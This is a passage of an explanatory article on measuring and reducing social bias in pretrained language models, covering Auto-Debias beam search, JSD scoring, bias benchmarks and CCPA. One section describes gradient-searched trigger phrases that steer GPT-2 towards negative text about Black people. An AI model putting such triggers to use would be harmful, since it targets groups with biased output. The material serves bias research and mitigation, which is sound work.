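# Prompt-based probing and distribution-alignment debiasing of pretrained language models

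## How prompts reveal social bias in a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. Developers pretrain one by adjusting a neural network until it predicts hidden or upcoming words well in a very large collection of text. Much of that text repeats stereotypes about women and men, ethnic groups and religions, and the network learns these along with grammar and facts. A model has a social bias when its predictions differ systematically between groups in a way that follows a stereotype. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar idea, that of ascribing a characteristic to a person because of their group.

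Prompt-based probing is one way to measure social bias in a language model. A tester gives the model a short text, called a prompt, then changes only the word for the group and compares the model's predictions. Debiasing, or reducing the bias, can start from the same comparison. If the predictions for "he" and "she" differ, further training can make them more similar. *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) automated both steps by searching for the prompts on which predictions differ most and then training the model to reduce the difference. Such bias is a practical concern because developers often train a pretrained model further for a downstream task, such as classifying biographies by occupation, and a stereotype in the original model may carry over.

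### From a sentence to a probability distribution

Take the sentence "The man had a job as [blank]". A masked language model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides of them. To use it here, a tester puts a special placeholder symbol in the position of the blank. The network computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, about 30,000 entries in BERT's case, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

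$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(w)}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{s(v)}}$$

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *s(w)* is the score of word *w* in the blank, and *V* is the vocabulary. The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The result is a distribution that gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, not only the most probable one. In Guo and colleagues' example, BERT fills the blank with "manager" for the man and "receptionist" for the woman.

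An autoregressive language model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, predicts each word from the words before it. When the blank stands at the end of the sentence this makes little practical difference. The model receives "The woman had a job as" and returns a distribution over the next word, through the same softmax. Move the blank to the front and the two kinds of model part ways. In "[blank] had a job as a manager", a masked model can use "manager" to predict the missing word, while an autoregressive model has no earlier words to go on. A tester can still compare "He had a job as a manager" with "She had a job as a manager" by scoring the complete sentences, since an autoregressive model gives a sentence the product of its word probabilities:

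$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Masked models do not directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so researchers approximate it by hiding one word at a time and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the hidden words. They call this sum a pseudo-log-likelihood, and at least one standard bias test depends on it.

Model size also affects how researchers can probe for bias. Li and colleagues distinguish medium-sized models, mostly under a billion parameters, which developers adapt by further training (fine-tuning), from much larger ones such as GPT-4, which users steer through prompts alone. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the larger models' internal representations, but they can observe how the models respond to prompts. Researchers therefore still use prompt-based probing, which they first designed for an earlier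 generation of models.

### Group words, stereotype words and an assumption about fairness

"Man" and "woman" in the example are group words, matched words that name different groups. "Manager" and "receptionist" are stereotype words, each of which a stereotype associates with one group. Guo and colleagues arrange group words in tuples, such as (he, she) for gender or (judaism, christianity, islam) for religion, and fill a slot in the prompt with each member of a tuple in turn. They call group words "target concepts" and stereotype words "attribute words", but Li and colleagues, explaining an older test, use "target" for stereotype words and "attribute" for group words.

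A difference between the two predictions counts as bias only given some view of what an unbiased model would do. The usual view is that the prediction should not depend on which group the sentence names. For a prompt *x* and any two group words *a* and *b* from the same tuple, it requires

$$p(w \mid x(a)) = p(w \mid x(b))$$

for every stereotype word *w*. Guo and colleagues took this assumption from Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, who had something narrower in mind. They studied classifiers that rate the toxicity or the sentiment of a comment, and they swapped the names of famous people in and out of otherwise identical sentences. The toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, although the two sentences express the same attitude. Over a set of real online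 comments, swapping in a name could flip the toxic label on roughly 10 to 40% of the sentences, depending on the threshold.

The same paper notes that the assumption fails when names carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" ought to receive different sentiment scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues answer that trends over a large and varied set of sentences still indicate a systematic bias, even if single sentences do not. Group words raise the same difficulty, since a model that gives "pregnant" a higher probability after "she is" than after "he is" has learned something true about the world. Guo and colleagues therefore compare predictions only over a list of stereotype words, and they stress that careless lists could break desirable connections between words. The method therefore depends heavily on these lists. Theirs came from earlier debiasing studies, which drew on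 psychology and other social sciences, and they concede that such lists are short and still missing for groups defined by income, education or literacy. Requiring equal predictions is also a value judgement, because a model whose predictions matched employment statistics would fail this test where most receptionists are women.

### From probing facts to probing stereotypes

Fill-in-the-blank prompts can also test which facts a model has stored. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned each fact into a sentence such as "Dante was born in [blank]" and checked whether the model ranked the right word first. Over some 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations, the larger version of BERT did so 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from text reached 33.8%, with generous help in matching names. For one-to-one relations,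 such as a country and its capital, BERT's figure was 74.5%.

Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation and found that, for some relations, another wording worked better or worse. They concluded that their results were a lower bound on what the models had stored. This argument applies only partly to bias. If one prompt shows no difference between "he" and "she", another still might. But a clumsy prompt can also create a gap between two group words, and there is no right answer to check that gap against. Factual answers can be checked, and an accident of wording is unlikely to produce thousands of correct ones.

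Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, applied the blank to bias in BERT. They hid the group word and left the occupation visible: how probable is "he" in "[blank] is a programmer", and how probable is "she"? Raw probabilities mislead here, because one pronoun may be more probable in such a sentence whatever the occupation. So they hid the occupation too, read off the probability of each pronoun in "[blank] is a [blank]", and used it as a baseline, which they call the prior probability:

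$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p(\text{he} \mid \text{"[blank] is a programmer"})}{p(\text{he} \mid \text{"[blank] is a [blank]"})}$$

The log probability bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.30 in the programmer sentence and "she" has 0.06, a fivefold gap. If their prior probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10, already a twofold gap, then the word "programmer" has multiplied the probability of "he" by 1.5 and that of "she" by 0.6. Correcting for the priors leaves a 2.5-fold gap, so the bias score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

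On five sets of associations from psychology, such as male and female words with career and family, this score showed an effect in BERT that was significant at the 1% level. An older method, which compares the vectors that represent words inside the network, found no significant effect at that level on any of the five. Kurita and colleagues also ran long lists of words through their templates. Among the job titles of a Maryland county's thousand best-paid employees, 88.5% leaned towards "he", but so did 80.0% of positive personality traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Because positive and negative traits leaned male at nearly the same rate, part of the lean in job titles probably does not come from a stereotype about well-paid jobs, and dividing by the prior has not removed that part.

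The correction also has a weakness with rare words. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (2022) tried it on names of nationalities in sentences like "[blank] are rude". BERT's probability estimates for rare words are unreliable, and their prior probabilities were extremely small. Dividing by them produced scores far larger than those of all the other words. The researchers abandoned the method and scored whole sentences instead.

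A natural way to probe an autoregressive model is to have it continue a prompt. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten openings, five about occupation ("XYZ worked as") and five about respect ("XYZ was known for"). They replaced XYZ with "the woman", "the man", "the Black person", "the White person", "the gay person" or "the straight person", and collected 500 continuations from the small version of GPT-2 for each group in each context. Because ordinary sentiment software rated a sentence about working as a pimp as neutral, they defined a new measure, regard, which is how favourably a text makes a group appear. They had people label about 300 samples and trained a BERT classifier on part of them, which reached an accuracy of nearly 80%. Black and gay people received more negative continuations in both contexts. Continuations were more negative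 for women after the occupation openings and for men after the respect openings.

That reversal is a good argument against relying on a handful of sentences. If Sheng and colleagues had written only one of their two sets, they would have reported a gender bias in one direction and missed the other. They suggested that more automatic methods could broaden the findings. Guo and colleagues argue that writing biased prompts by hand is laborious at any scale, and that models are highly sensitive to how a prompt is worded. Kurita and colleagues used only two or three sentence frames per topic. People also tend to write prompts for the stereotypes they already have in mind, so an association that nobody suspects goes untested.

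### A number for the difference between two distributions

A computer can search for revealing prompts only if it has a single number to maximise. The usual starting point is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a distribution *p* from a distribution *q*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

The measure sums the logarithm of *p*/*q* over all words, weighting each term by *p*. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is inconvenient because exchanging *p* and *q* changes its value, and because it becomes infinite if *q* gives zero probability to a word that *p* allows.

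The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both by measuring how far each distribution lies from their common mean. For *m* distributions with mean *p̄*,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_m) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Order no longer matters. Nor can the result be infinite, because the mean is above zero wherever any of the distributions is.

Suppose a tester looks only at "manager" and "receptionist" and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, with these results:

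| Group word | manager | receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| he | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| she | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| mean | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The distance of each row from the mean is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{he} \,\|\, \text{mean}) = 0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.80}{0.55} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.20}{0.45} \approx 0.138$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{she} \,\|\, \text{mean}) = 0.3 \ln \tfrac{0.30}{0.55} + 0.7 \ln \tfrac{0.70}{0.45} \approx 0.127$$

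and the JSD is the average of the two, about 0.133. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. (The direct KL divergence would be 0.534 from "he" to "she" and 0.583 in the other direction.) For two distributions the JSD cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693, a value it reaches when they have no word in common. With base-2 logarithms the ceiling is 1 and the example comes to 0.19. The ceiling rises with the number of groups, to ln 3 or about 1.10 for three religions, so a JSD over three groups is not directly comparable with one over two.

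The JSD measures the size of a difference but not its direction. If the rows for "he" and "she" were swapped, so that "manager" was associated with "she", the result would still be 0.133. Whether a large value reflects a stereotype depends on which words are compared.

### Four benchmark tests

Researchers who debias a model need to test it on something other than the prompts they used for training. Papers in this area often use three tests of social bias and one of general language ability.

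**SEAT**, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, works on the vectors inside the network and involves no blank. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and "This is a friend", and used the cosine of the angle between two sentence vectors as a measure of their similarity. With *X* and *Y* as the sentences for two groups and *s* as a sentence's mean similarity to one set of stereotype sentences minus its mean similarity to the opposite set, the effect size is

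$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y} s(w)}$$

and the ideal value is 0. May and colleagues caution that the test can detect the presence of bias but not its absence.

**CrowS-Pairs** consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers in the United States, and covers nine kinds of bias. The two sentences of a pair differ only in the group they mention, and one is more stereotyped than the other. In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) compute a pseudo-log-likelihood over the words the two sentences share, and report how often the more stereotyped sentence gets the higher value. The ideal is 50%; BERT scored 60.5%, and the later masked models RoBERTa and ALBERT scored 64.1% and 67.0%. Some later papers compute the score differently. In *MABEL*, for instance, He, Xia and colleagues (2022)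 compare the probabilities of the words that differ, so CrowS-Pairs scores from different papers may not measure the same quantity. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that the pairs also suit autoregressive models, but that short, isolated sentences miss any bias that depends on a longer context.

**StereoSet** offers three continuations for each context: one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one that makes no sense. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, derive two percentages from about 17,000 such triplets. The stereotype score (*ss*) is the share of cases in which the stereotyped option is more probable than its opposite, ideally 50. The language-modelling score (*lms*) is the share in which a meaningful option beats the senseless one, ideally 100. The second score is necessary because a model that guesses at random gets a perfect 50 on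 the first. The idealized context association test score, or ICAT, combines them:

$$\mathrm{ICAT} = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\ 100 - ss)}{50}$$

An ideal model has an ICAT score of 100, a random one scores 50, and one that always ranks the stereotype higher scores 0. A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 scores 72. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), a study of models stored at reduced numerical precision, still uses the measure but rescales it to between 0 and 1 and inverts it, so that lower is better.

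**GLUE** (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is a set of nine English tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It does not test for bias, but debiasing studies use it to check that a model still works after debiasing. In one task, CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. The CoLA score is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing.

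### Social bias and measurement bias

All of these scores can be distorted by measurement bias, a systematic error in the test, as distinct from social bias in the model. For example, Nangia and colleagues note that a model may assign a higher probability to "John" than to "Shaniqua" simply because "John" occurs more often in the training text. A test that compared the probabilities of the names would then record a racial bias whatever the rest of the sentence was about. Their method therefore scores only the other words, given the names. Kurita and colleagues found that some group words made their templates ungrammatical, which lowered the probabilities, so they switched to words that fit the templates.

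Unlike debiasing, repairs like these correct the measurement without changing the model. Sometimes a test's own results suggest that the test is flawed. May and colleagues used SEAT, with word sets of equal size, to test two nearly equivalent stereotypes: that men go with mathematics and women with the arts, and that men go with science and women with the arts. For BERT, the first association was highly significant (p = 0.00001) and the second was not significant (p = 0.14). It is hard to think of a social bias that would apply to mathematics but not to science. May and colleagues suspected that the template sentences were not as neutral as they look, or that cosine was a poor measure of similarity for models of this type.

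## Searching for the prompts that show the largest difference between groups

Auto-Debias, by Guo and colleagues, replaces the tester's guesswork with an automatic search that tries a very large number of word sequences, scores each one and keeps the best. Two earlier automatic searches, one for facts and skills and one for bias in generated text, raised problems that also affect how far the results of Auto-Debias can be trusted.

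### AutoPrompt: following the gradient

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tests what a masked language model can do without further training. To see whether BERT can tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones, Shin and colleagues give it each review followed by a few "trigger" words, which are the same for every review, and then a blank. BERT has classified the reviews correctly if it fills the blank with words linked to praise after favourable reviews and with words linked to criticism after hostile ones.

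The search begins with placeholders in all the trigger positions and improves one position at a time. Testing the whole vocabulary in each position would take tens of thousands of runs, so Shin and colleagues use a shortcut. The network represents each word *w* by a vector *e<sub>w</sub>*. The gradient gives the direction in which the vector in a trigger position would have to move to make the right answer *y* more probable. Words whose vectors point furthest in that direction are the promising ones:

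$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k} \left[ e_w^{\top} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \right]$$

The bracket is only a linear estimate of a swap's effect, so the program runs the model on each of the *k* candidates (10 to 100) and keeps the word that does best. One round takes about as much computation as a single training step plus *k* ordinary predictions.

The search produced strange prompts that outperformed handwritten ones. RoBERTa classified 85.2% of the reviews correctly when they were followed by the handwritten prompt "this movie was [blank]", and 91.4% when they were followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally [blank]". On the facts that Petroni and colleagues had collected, the smaller version of BERT ranked the right word first 31.1% of the time with handwritten prompts and 43.3% with prompts found by the search. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains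 more factual knowledge than earlier estimates had suggested. They reasoned that a prompt can only bring out knowledge the model already has, because the search doesn't change the model's weights.

That reasoning has a gap, because the search learns from up to 1,000 known facts for each relation. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined what it had learned. For the relation "position held", the search chose the words "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and with them BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. Shin and colleagues had banned proper nouns and correct answers from the trigger words to prevent this, but the ban did not exclude "consecrated". Zhong and colleagues then split the test facts into easy ones, which simple models could predict from the search's training examples, and hard ones. AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts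 by 68.2% to 41.5% on the easy facts but by only 26.7% to 24.3% on the hard ones, so most of the gain was on facts that could be predicted from the training examples.

### Trigger phrases that raise or lower bias

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, applied a similar gradient search to social bias. They looked for a short phrase that, placed in front of an opening such as "The man was described as", changes how favourably GPT-2 continues it. As targets they used some 300 short texts that people had labelled for regard, the measure from their earlier study of GPT-2. To turn the model against group *d*₁ and in favour of group *d*₂, the search maximises

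$$F(\text{neg}, d_1) + F(\text{pos}, d_2) - F(\text{pos}, d_1) - F(\text{neg}, d_2)$$

where *F(r, d)* adds up the log probabilities of all the target texts with regard *r*, given the trigger phrase and an opening that names group *d*. The search starts from "the the the the the the" and swaps words until no swap helps, which takes an hour or two on one graphics card.

One trigger phrase the search found, "Ministers UNESCO lang stressed MemorTIT", was meant to produce negative text about Black people and positive text about White people. The continuations drifted towards international relations, and their frequent words included "terrorist" and "criminal" for the Black person and "diplomat" for the White person. A second trigger, "Konami Overwatch Blade Asylum Tropical GAME", was meant to do the reverse and moved the text towards video games. For each group, Sheng and colleagues compared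 1,000 continuations with a trigger against 1,000 without one. Triggers could strengthen or reverse GPT-2's existing bias for gender, race and sexual orientation.

These reversals complicate using a search to measure bias. Without a trigger, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than White people, yet a search could still find words that reversed this. A successful trigger shows what a model can be made to do, which may differ from what it usually does. The difficulty of producing a given bias may be more informative. It was harder to make the model write negatively about White people than about Black people, and this imbalance was larger than the one between straight and gay people. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the bias already in the model partly explains such differences.

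They also ran the opposite search, for a phrase that makes neutral and positive text more probable for both groups. DialoGPT, a conversational model, had an average regard score of 0.30 in answers about people with popular Black names and 0.37 for popular White names. Putting the phrase in front of the input raised the averages to 0.53 and 0.52. For names not used in the search, the gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.02. *Auto-Search and Refinement* extends this work to large language models by automatically searching for "Fairwords" that reduce gender bias when added to a request.

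### The Auto-Debias search, line by line

Guo and colleagues use neither gradients nor labelled examples. Their search needs only the model's predictions, and its target is the difference between groups itself. Every prompt has the same form:

$$\text{group word} + \text{searched words} + [\text{blank}]$$

The searched words come from a list of the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. BERT's own vocabulary would have served too, but Guo and colleagues avoided it because it contains punctuation marks, fragments of words and meaningless entries. The method is a variant of beam search, which builds a sequence one word at a time and carries forward only a fixed number of the best partial sequences. That number is the beam width, here 100. The procedure runs as follows:

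1. Treat each of the 5,000 words as a candidate.
2. Put each group word of a tuple in front of the candidate, which gives "he professional [blank]" and "she professional [blank]", for instance, and read off the model's probabilities for the stereotype words in the blank.
3. Compute the JSD between the groups' results.
4. Add the 100 candidates with the highest JSD to the collection of biased prompts.
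5. Extend each of those 100 by every word on the list, which makes 500,000 new candidates, and return to step 2.
6. Stop once the prompts with five searched words are in the collection.

The second stage of Auto-Debias fine-tunes the model on 500 biased prompts, 100 for each of five lengths. Guo and colleagues give the score for a single tuple but do not explain how the search combines (he, she) with (man, woman) and the other pairs. *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same beam width, maximum length and candidate list in its own method, and sums the JSD over all the tuples.

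### One step by hand

Shrink the problem to four candidate words, a beam width of 2, the pair (he, she) and two stereotype words, "manager" and "receptionist", whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that the model returns these (invented) figures for one-word prompts:

| Searched word | p(manager) after "he" | p(manager) after "she" | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| domestic | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| professional | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.051 |
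| became | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.012 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.001 |

"Domestic" and "professional" go into the collection. The search then extends each of them by all four words and scores the eight results. If "professional domestic" gives "manager" a probability of 0.80 after "he" and 0.20 after "she", its JSD is 0.193, easily high enough to enter the collection. Suppose the runner-up is "domestic became", with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and a JSD of 0.082. It is also added, although its JSD is lower than that of "domestic" alone, because the algorithm keeps a fixed number of prompts at every length, whether or not the extra word has increased the JSD.

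Now suppose that "became professional" would have given 0.90 and 0.20. Its JSD of 0.275 would be the highest, but the search never scores it because it discarded "became" in the first round. The search therefore returns the best prompts it reached, which are not necessarily the best possible ones, although *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which still uses Auto-Debias as a baseline, describes them as maximally exposing gender or racial bias. The prompt format also limits the search, because the group word always comes first and the blank last. No beam width would let it find a sentence such as "The nurse said that she was [blank]", where the revealing words come before the pronoun.

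### What the search costs

The first round scores 5,000 candidates and each of the other four scores 500,000:

$$5{,}000 + 4 \times (100 \times 5{,}000) = 2{,}005{,}000$$

The model has to process each candidate once for every group word. One pair of group words requires 4.01 million predictions, and ten pairs require 40.1 million if all of them count towards the score. The inputs are only a few words long, so a graphics card can process many at once. An exhaustive search would be infeasible because 5,000 words form about 3 × 10¹⁸ five-word sequences.

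AutoPrompt's gradient shortcut would require far fewer predictions because it tests at most 100 words per step. But it changes a single prompt one position at a time and returns the best prompt it finds, whereas Guo and colleagues wanted several hundred. Beam search finds that many in one run. It also needs only the model's probabilities for a fixed list of words, without access to the model's internals.

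### Which probabilities count

In the toy example, the probabilities of the two stereotype words added up to 1. In a real model, the rest of the vocabulary has most of the probability, and "manager" and "receptionist" together might get 1%. Guo and colleagues define the probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but according to a comment in their algorithm, the search considers only the stereotype words. They do not say whether the search rescales those words' probabilities to add up to 1 before it computes the JSD.

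Rescaling the probabilities affects which prompts the search selects. The pair of distributions from the first section, 0.80 and 0.20 against 0.30 and 0.70, has a JSD of 0.133. If the two words share only 1% of the total probability after both "he" and "she", the score without rescaling is a hundredth of that, or 0.00133. The search would then favor prompts that are likely to be followed by a stereotype word. With rescaling, a prompt that almost never leads to a stereotype word could still score highest because of differences among tiny probabilities.

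Rescaling can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the model gives "manager" a probability of 8% and "receptionist" 2% after "he", but 1.6% and 0.4% after "she". The ratio is four to one for both groups, so the rescaled JSD is zero, while the JSD without rescaling is about 0.015. Yet the model is five times as likely to continue with one of these jobs after "he", which a tester using occupations as the stereotype words would want to know.

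### What the found prompts look like

Guo and colleagues print some of the prompts that the search found for gender in BERT:

| Number of searched words | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | substitute, premier, liberal, acting, professional, political |
| 2 | united domestic, substitute foreign, professional domestic |
| 3 | professional domestic real, bulgarian domestic assisted, former united free |
| 4 | professional domestic central victoria, former united choice for |
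| 5 | former united choice for new, united former feature right and |

Guo and colleagues concede that the prompts are ungrammatical, but point out that some contain words related to stereotypes, such as "professional", "political" and "liberal". That connection is harder to argue for "bulgarian", "victoria" or "and". The printed words also include "substitute", "united", "premier" and "athletic", which would fit in a football report, so the search may have picked up the language of men's sport, though the paper does not discuss this.

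The table also shows that the prompts are closely related. "Former united choice for new" adds one word to "former united choice for", and "professional domestic" begins two longer entries. Beam search builds new prompts by extending earlier ones, so the 500 prompts represent far fewer than 500 separate discoveries. A peculiarity in how BERT handles "former united" could account for dozens of them.

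The two versions of an ungrammatical prompt such as "he professional domestic [blank]" differ only in the group word, so any difference in the predictions must come from that word and its interaction with the rest of the prompt. In that respect, the prompt is as good a probe as a grammatical sentence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the size of the difference but not its direction, so a "biased prompt" is one that produces a large difference, whether or not that difference follows a stereotype.

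A difference found with such a string is less certain to carry over to ordinary sentences. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, compared AutoPrompt's strings with human prompts for the same facts on two autoregressive models. In the smaller model, the searched strings produced more correct answers (43.4% against 29.5%), although their perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text, was almost seventy times as high. The two sorts of prompt also activated different parts of the network. On a scale of 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same sort, but between 13 and 26 for prompts of different sorts. More similar human prompts led to the same answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53. Between human and searched prompts, the correlation was 0.11.

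If the same holds for bias, a tester can learn rather little about the gap in "She works as a [blank]" from a gap after "professional domestic". However, Kervadec and colleagues studied facts rather than bias. AutoPrompt's strings also contain word fragments, which the Wikipedia list used by Auto-Debias leaves out, so Auto-Debias prompts may be less unfamiliar to a model than AutoPrompt's, though nobody seems to have measured this.

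### A maximum is not a frequency

The 500 prompts are the top 0.025% of the candidates the search scored. At each of the longer lengths, the search was stricter and selected only 100 out of 500,000. If the scores at one of those lengths followed a bell curve, every prompt selected there would score more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average. A high JSD on these prompts therefore shows that BERT treats "he" and "she" very differently in some contexts, but it doesn't show how often a user would come across one. To measure that, a tester would have to draw sentences from the texts that people actually feed to the model and report the average difference, or the share of sentences in which it exceeds some threshold.

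Because the search is so large, a high score may also not reflect social bias. A model's predictions differ a little after any two words, and a search over two million strings will find the prompts that make the difference largest. A simple control would be to run the same search on a pair that no stereotype separates, such as "John" and "James". If the best prompts for that pair reached a JSD close to that of the best prompts for (he, she), much of the score would be due to the search itself. Zhong and colleagues ran a similar control for facts. They replaced BERT's word vectors with random ones, and AutoPrompt still found prompts that elicited some correct answers. When they randomised the whole network, AutoPrompt's accuracy fell to 0%. Guo and colleagues report no such baseline for bias.

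They report only one search, on the original model, and they then use the prompts it returned for fine-tuning. A new search on the debiased model would show whether the largest differences had shrunk or merely moved to prompts outside the 500. They compare the two stages to adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs chosen to make it fail, but such training commonly looks for new failures as the system changes.

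### Is the search more objective than handwriting?

Guo and colleagues argue that doing without handwritten prompts would make the whole debiasing process more objective. In their conclusion, they also suggest that Auto-Debias is perhaps more objective than earlier methods that depend heavily on handmade lists of stereotype words. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the method, which takes its own lists from two of those earlier studies.

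The first claim is partly right. The tester no longer chooses the wording, so nobody can pick, even unconsciously, the sentences that make a model look worst. The search may also find contexts that no one would have thought of, but only for stereotypes that the word lists already cover. If the list contains occupations, the search looks for strings that separate the groups by occupation, and a model that associated honesty less with women would go undetected unless somebody had put a word like "honest" on the list. People now exercise their judgement in choosing the lists instead of the sentences, and a reader of the results is less likely to notice it there.

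The group words also need scrutiny. For race, Guo and colleagues print two lists of ten entries. Matched in order, the lists pair "black" with "white" and "african" with "caucasian", but also "africa" with "america" and "africa" with "europe". A search over the last two pairs may well find prompts that make BERT's predictions differ because of the continents' geography or history, which has little to do with how BERT represents Black and White people. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that "black" and "white" also have many uses that do not refer to people.

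None of this is unique to Auto-Debias. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected the word lists from earlier studies of bias and traced their origins. Researchers often reuse a list made for one context in another, with little guidance on how to choose. In case studies of three collections of English text, Antoniak and Mimno found that the lists carry their own social biases and linguistic features, which can affect the measurements. They ask researchers to document and evaluate a list before relying on it. Guo and colleagues name their sources and print the racial group words, which papers do not always do, but they do not test how the results would change with another list.

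One proposal to avoid relying on psychologists' choice of stereotype words is to let the model supply them. A tester would enter "the man has a job as [blank]" and "the woman has a job as [blank]" and collect the job titles the model returns. The resulting lists would still depend on a handwritten prompt, which the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The missing comparison

Guo and colleagues compare Auto-Debias as a whole with other debiasing methods, but they do not compare the searched prompts with random or handwritten ones. That comparison would help show whether searching two million candidates is worthwhile. Without it, two explanations of the method's results remain open. The search may find the contexts in which the bias is strongest, so that training on them removes more of it. Or the choice of prompt may hardly matter, and training a model to make equal predictions after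 "he" and "she" may have much the same effect whatever words come between the pronoun and the predicted word.

Fine-tuning a model on five hundred random strings, drawn from the same 5,000 words without a search, would test whether the search is needed. If that model scored as well on the benchmarks, the search would be unnecessary. Handwritten prompts would also be worth testing because they resemble the sentences that users write. They might lead to smaller changes in the JSD and larger ones in practice, or the reverse. I suspect that searched prompts beat random ones by a wide margin on the JSD, since they were selected for it, and by a much smaller margin on other tests, but the paper has no evidence either way.

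Later studies have run comparisons of this type. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023), whose method trains vectors in place of prompt words, repeated its experiments on BERT without prompts and found that debiasing was less effective. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that Auto-Debias lacks. It tests image generators with 100 prompts from each of three sources: its own search, a language model, and a gradient search. For each set, it reports the bias that the prompts bring out, their perplexity under GPT-2 as a rough check on whether a person might plausibly have typed them, and the number that reveal the group they are supposed to leave unspecified.

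## Later methods: learned vectors, phrases and prompts written by language models

The beam search in Auto-Debias can only return strings of common English words, and each string is followed by a blank that holds a single word. Methods published since 2023 dropped one or the other of these limits, and the newest ones, built for chat models, have no blank.

### CCPA: vectors in place of words

Since a language model represents words as vectors, a prompt can also consist of vectors that match no word. A program can adjust these vectors in small steps, much as it adjusts a network's weights. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* introduces CCPA, a method that learns vectors that make the model's representations of two nearly identical sentences as different as possible. CCPA then trains the model to represent the two sentences alike.

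The training data are 10,510 sentences from five collections of English text, including film reviews, Wikipedia articles and Reddit posts. Each sentence contains a word from one of ten gender pairs, such as he/she or father/mother, and a program makes a copy in which the other word of the pair replaces it.

In the first stage, CCPA puts the same few vectors (three in the basic version) in front of both sentences. The language model's weights stay fixed while a small second network learns the vectors by minimising

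$$\cos(z, z') + \alpha \sqrt{(z - S)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - S)}$$

Here *z* and *z'* are the model's vectors for the two sentences, and a lower cosine means that they lie further apart. The second term is the Mahalanobis distance between the sentences with the prompt and *S*, the training sentences without it. The covariance Σ measures how much the vectors for *S* vary in each direction. A shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 10 where it is 0.1. Without this term, the program could separate the pair by pushing both vectors into a region where no ordinary sentence lies, and they would lose their meaning. The weight α is 0.005.

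In the second stage, the prompt vectors stay fixed and the language model's own weights change. For a batch of *n* sentences, contrastive training raises the value of

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i, z'_i)/\tau}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant, here 1. The numerator grows when a sentence and its gender-swapped copy have similar vectors. The denominator grows when different sentences in the batch resemble each other, which stops the model from succeeding by giving every sentence the same vector. Some ordinary training on hidden words runs alongside, so that the model does not lose its grasp of language.

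CCPA compares whole sentences, so it needs no list of stereotype words. But it has no way to exempt legitimate differences from debiasing, such as the link between "she" and "pregnant".

The researchers also trained BERT without the prompt vectors, which gives the most direct evidence so far on whether difficult prompts help. The scores below cover gender only, and the SEAT figure is the average size of the effect over six tests:

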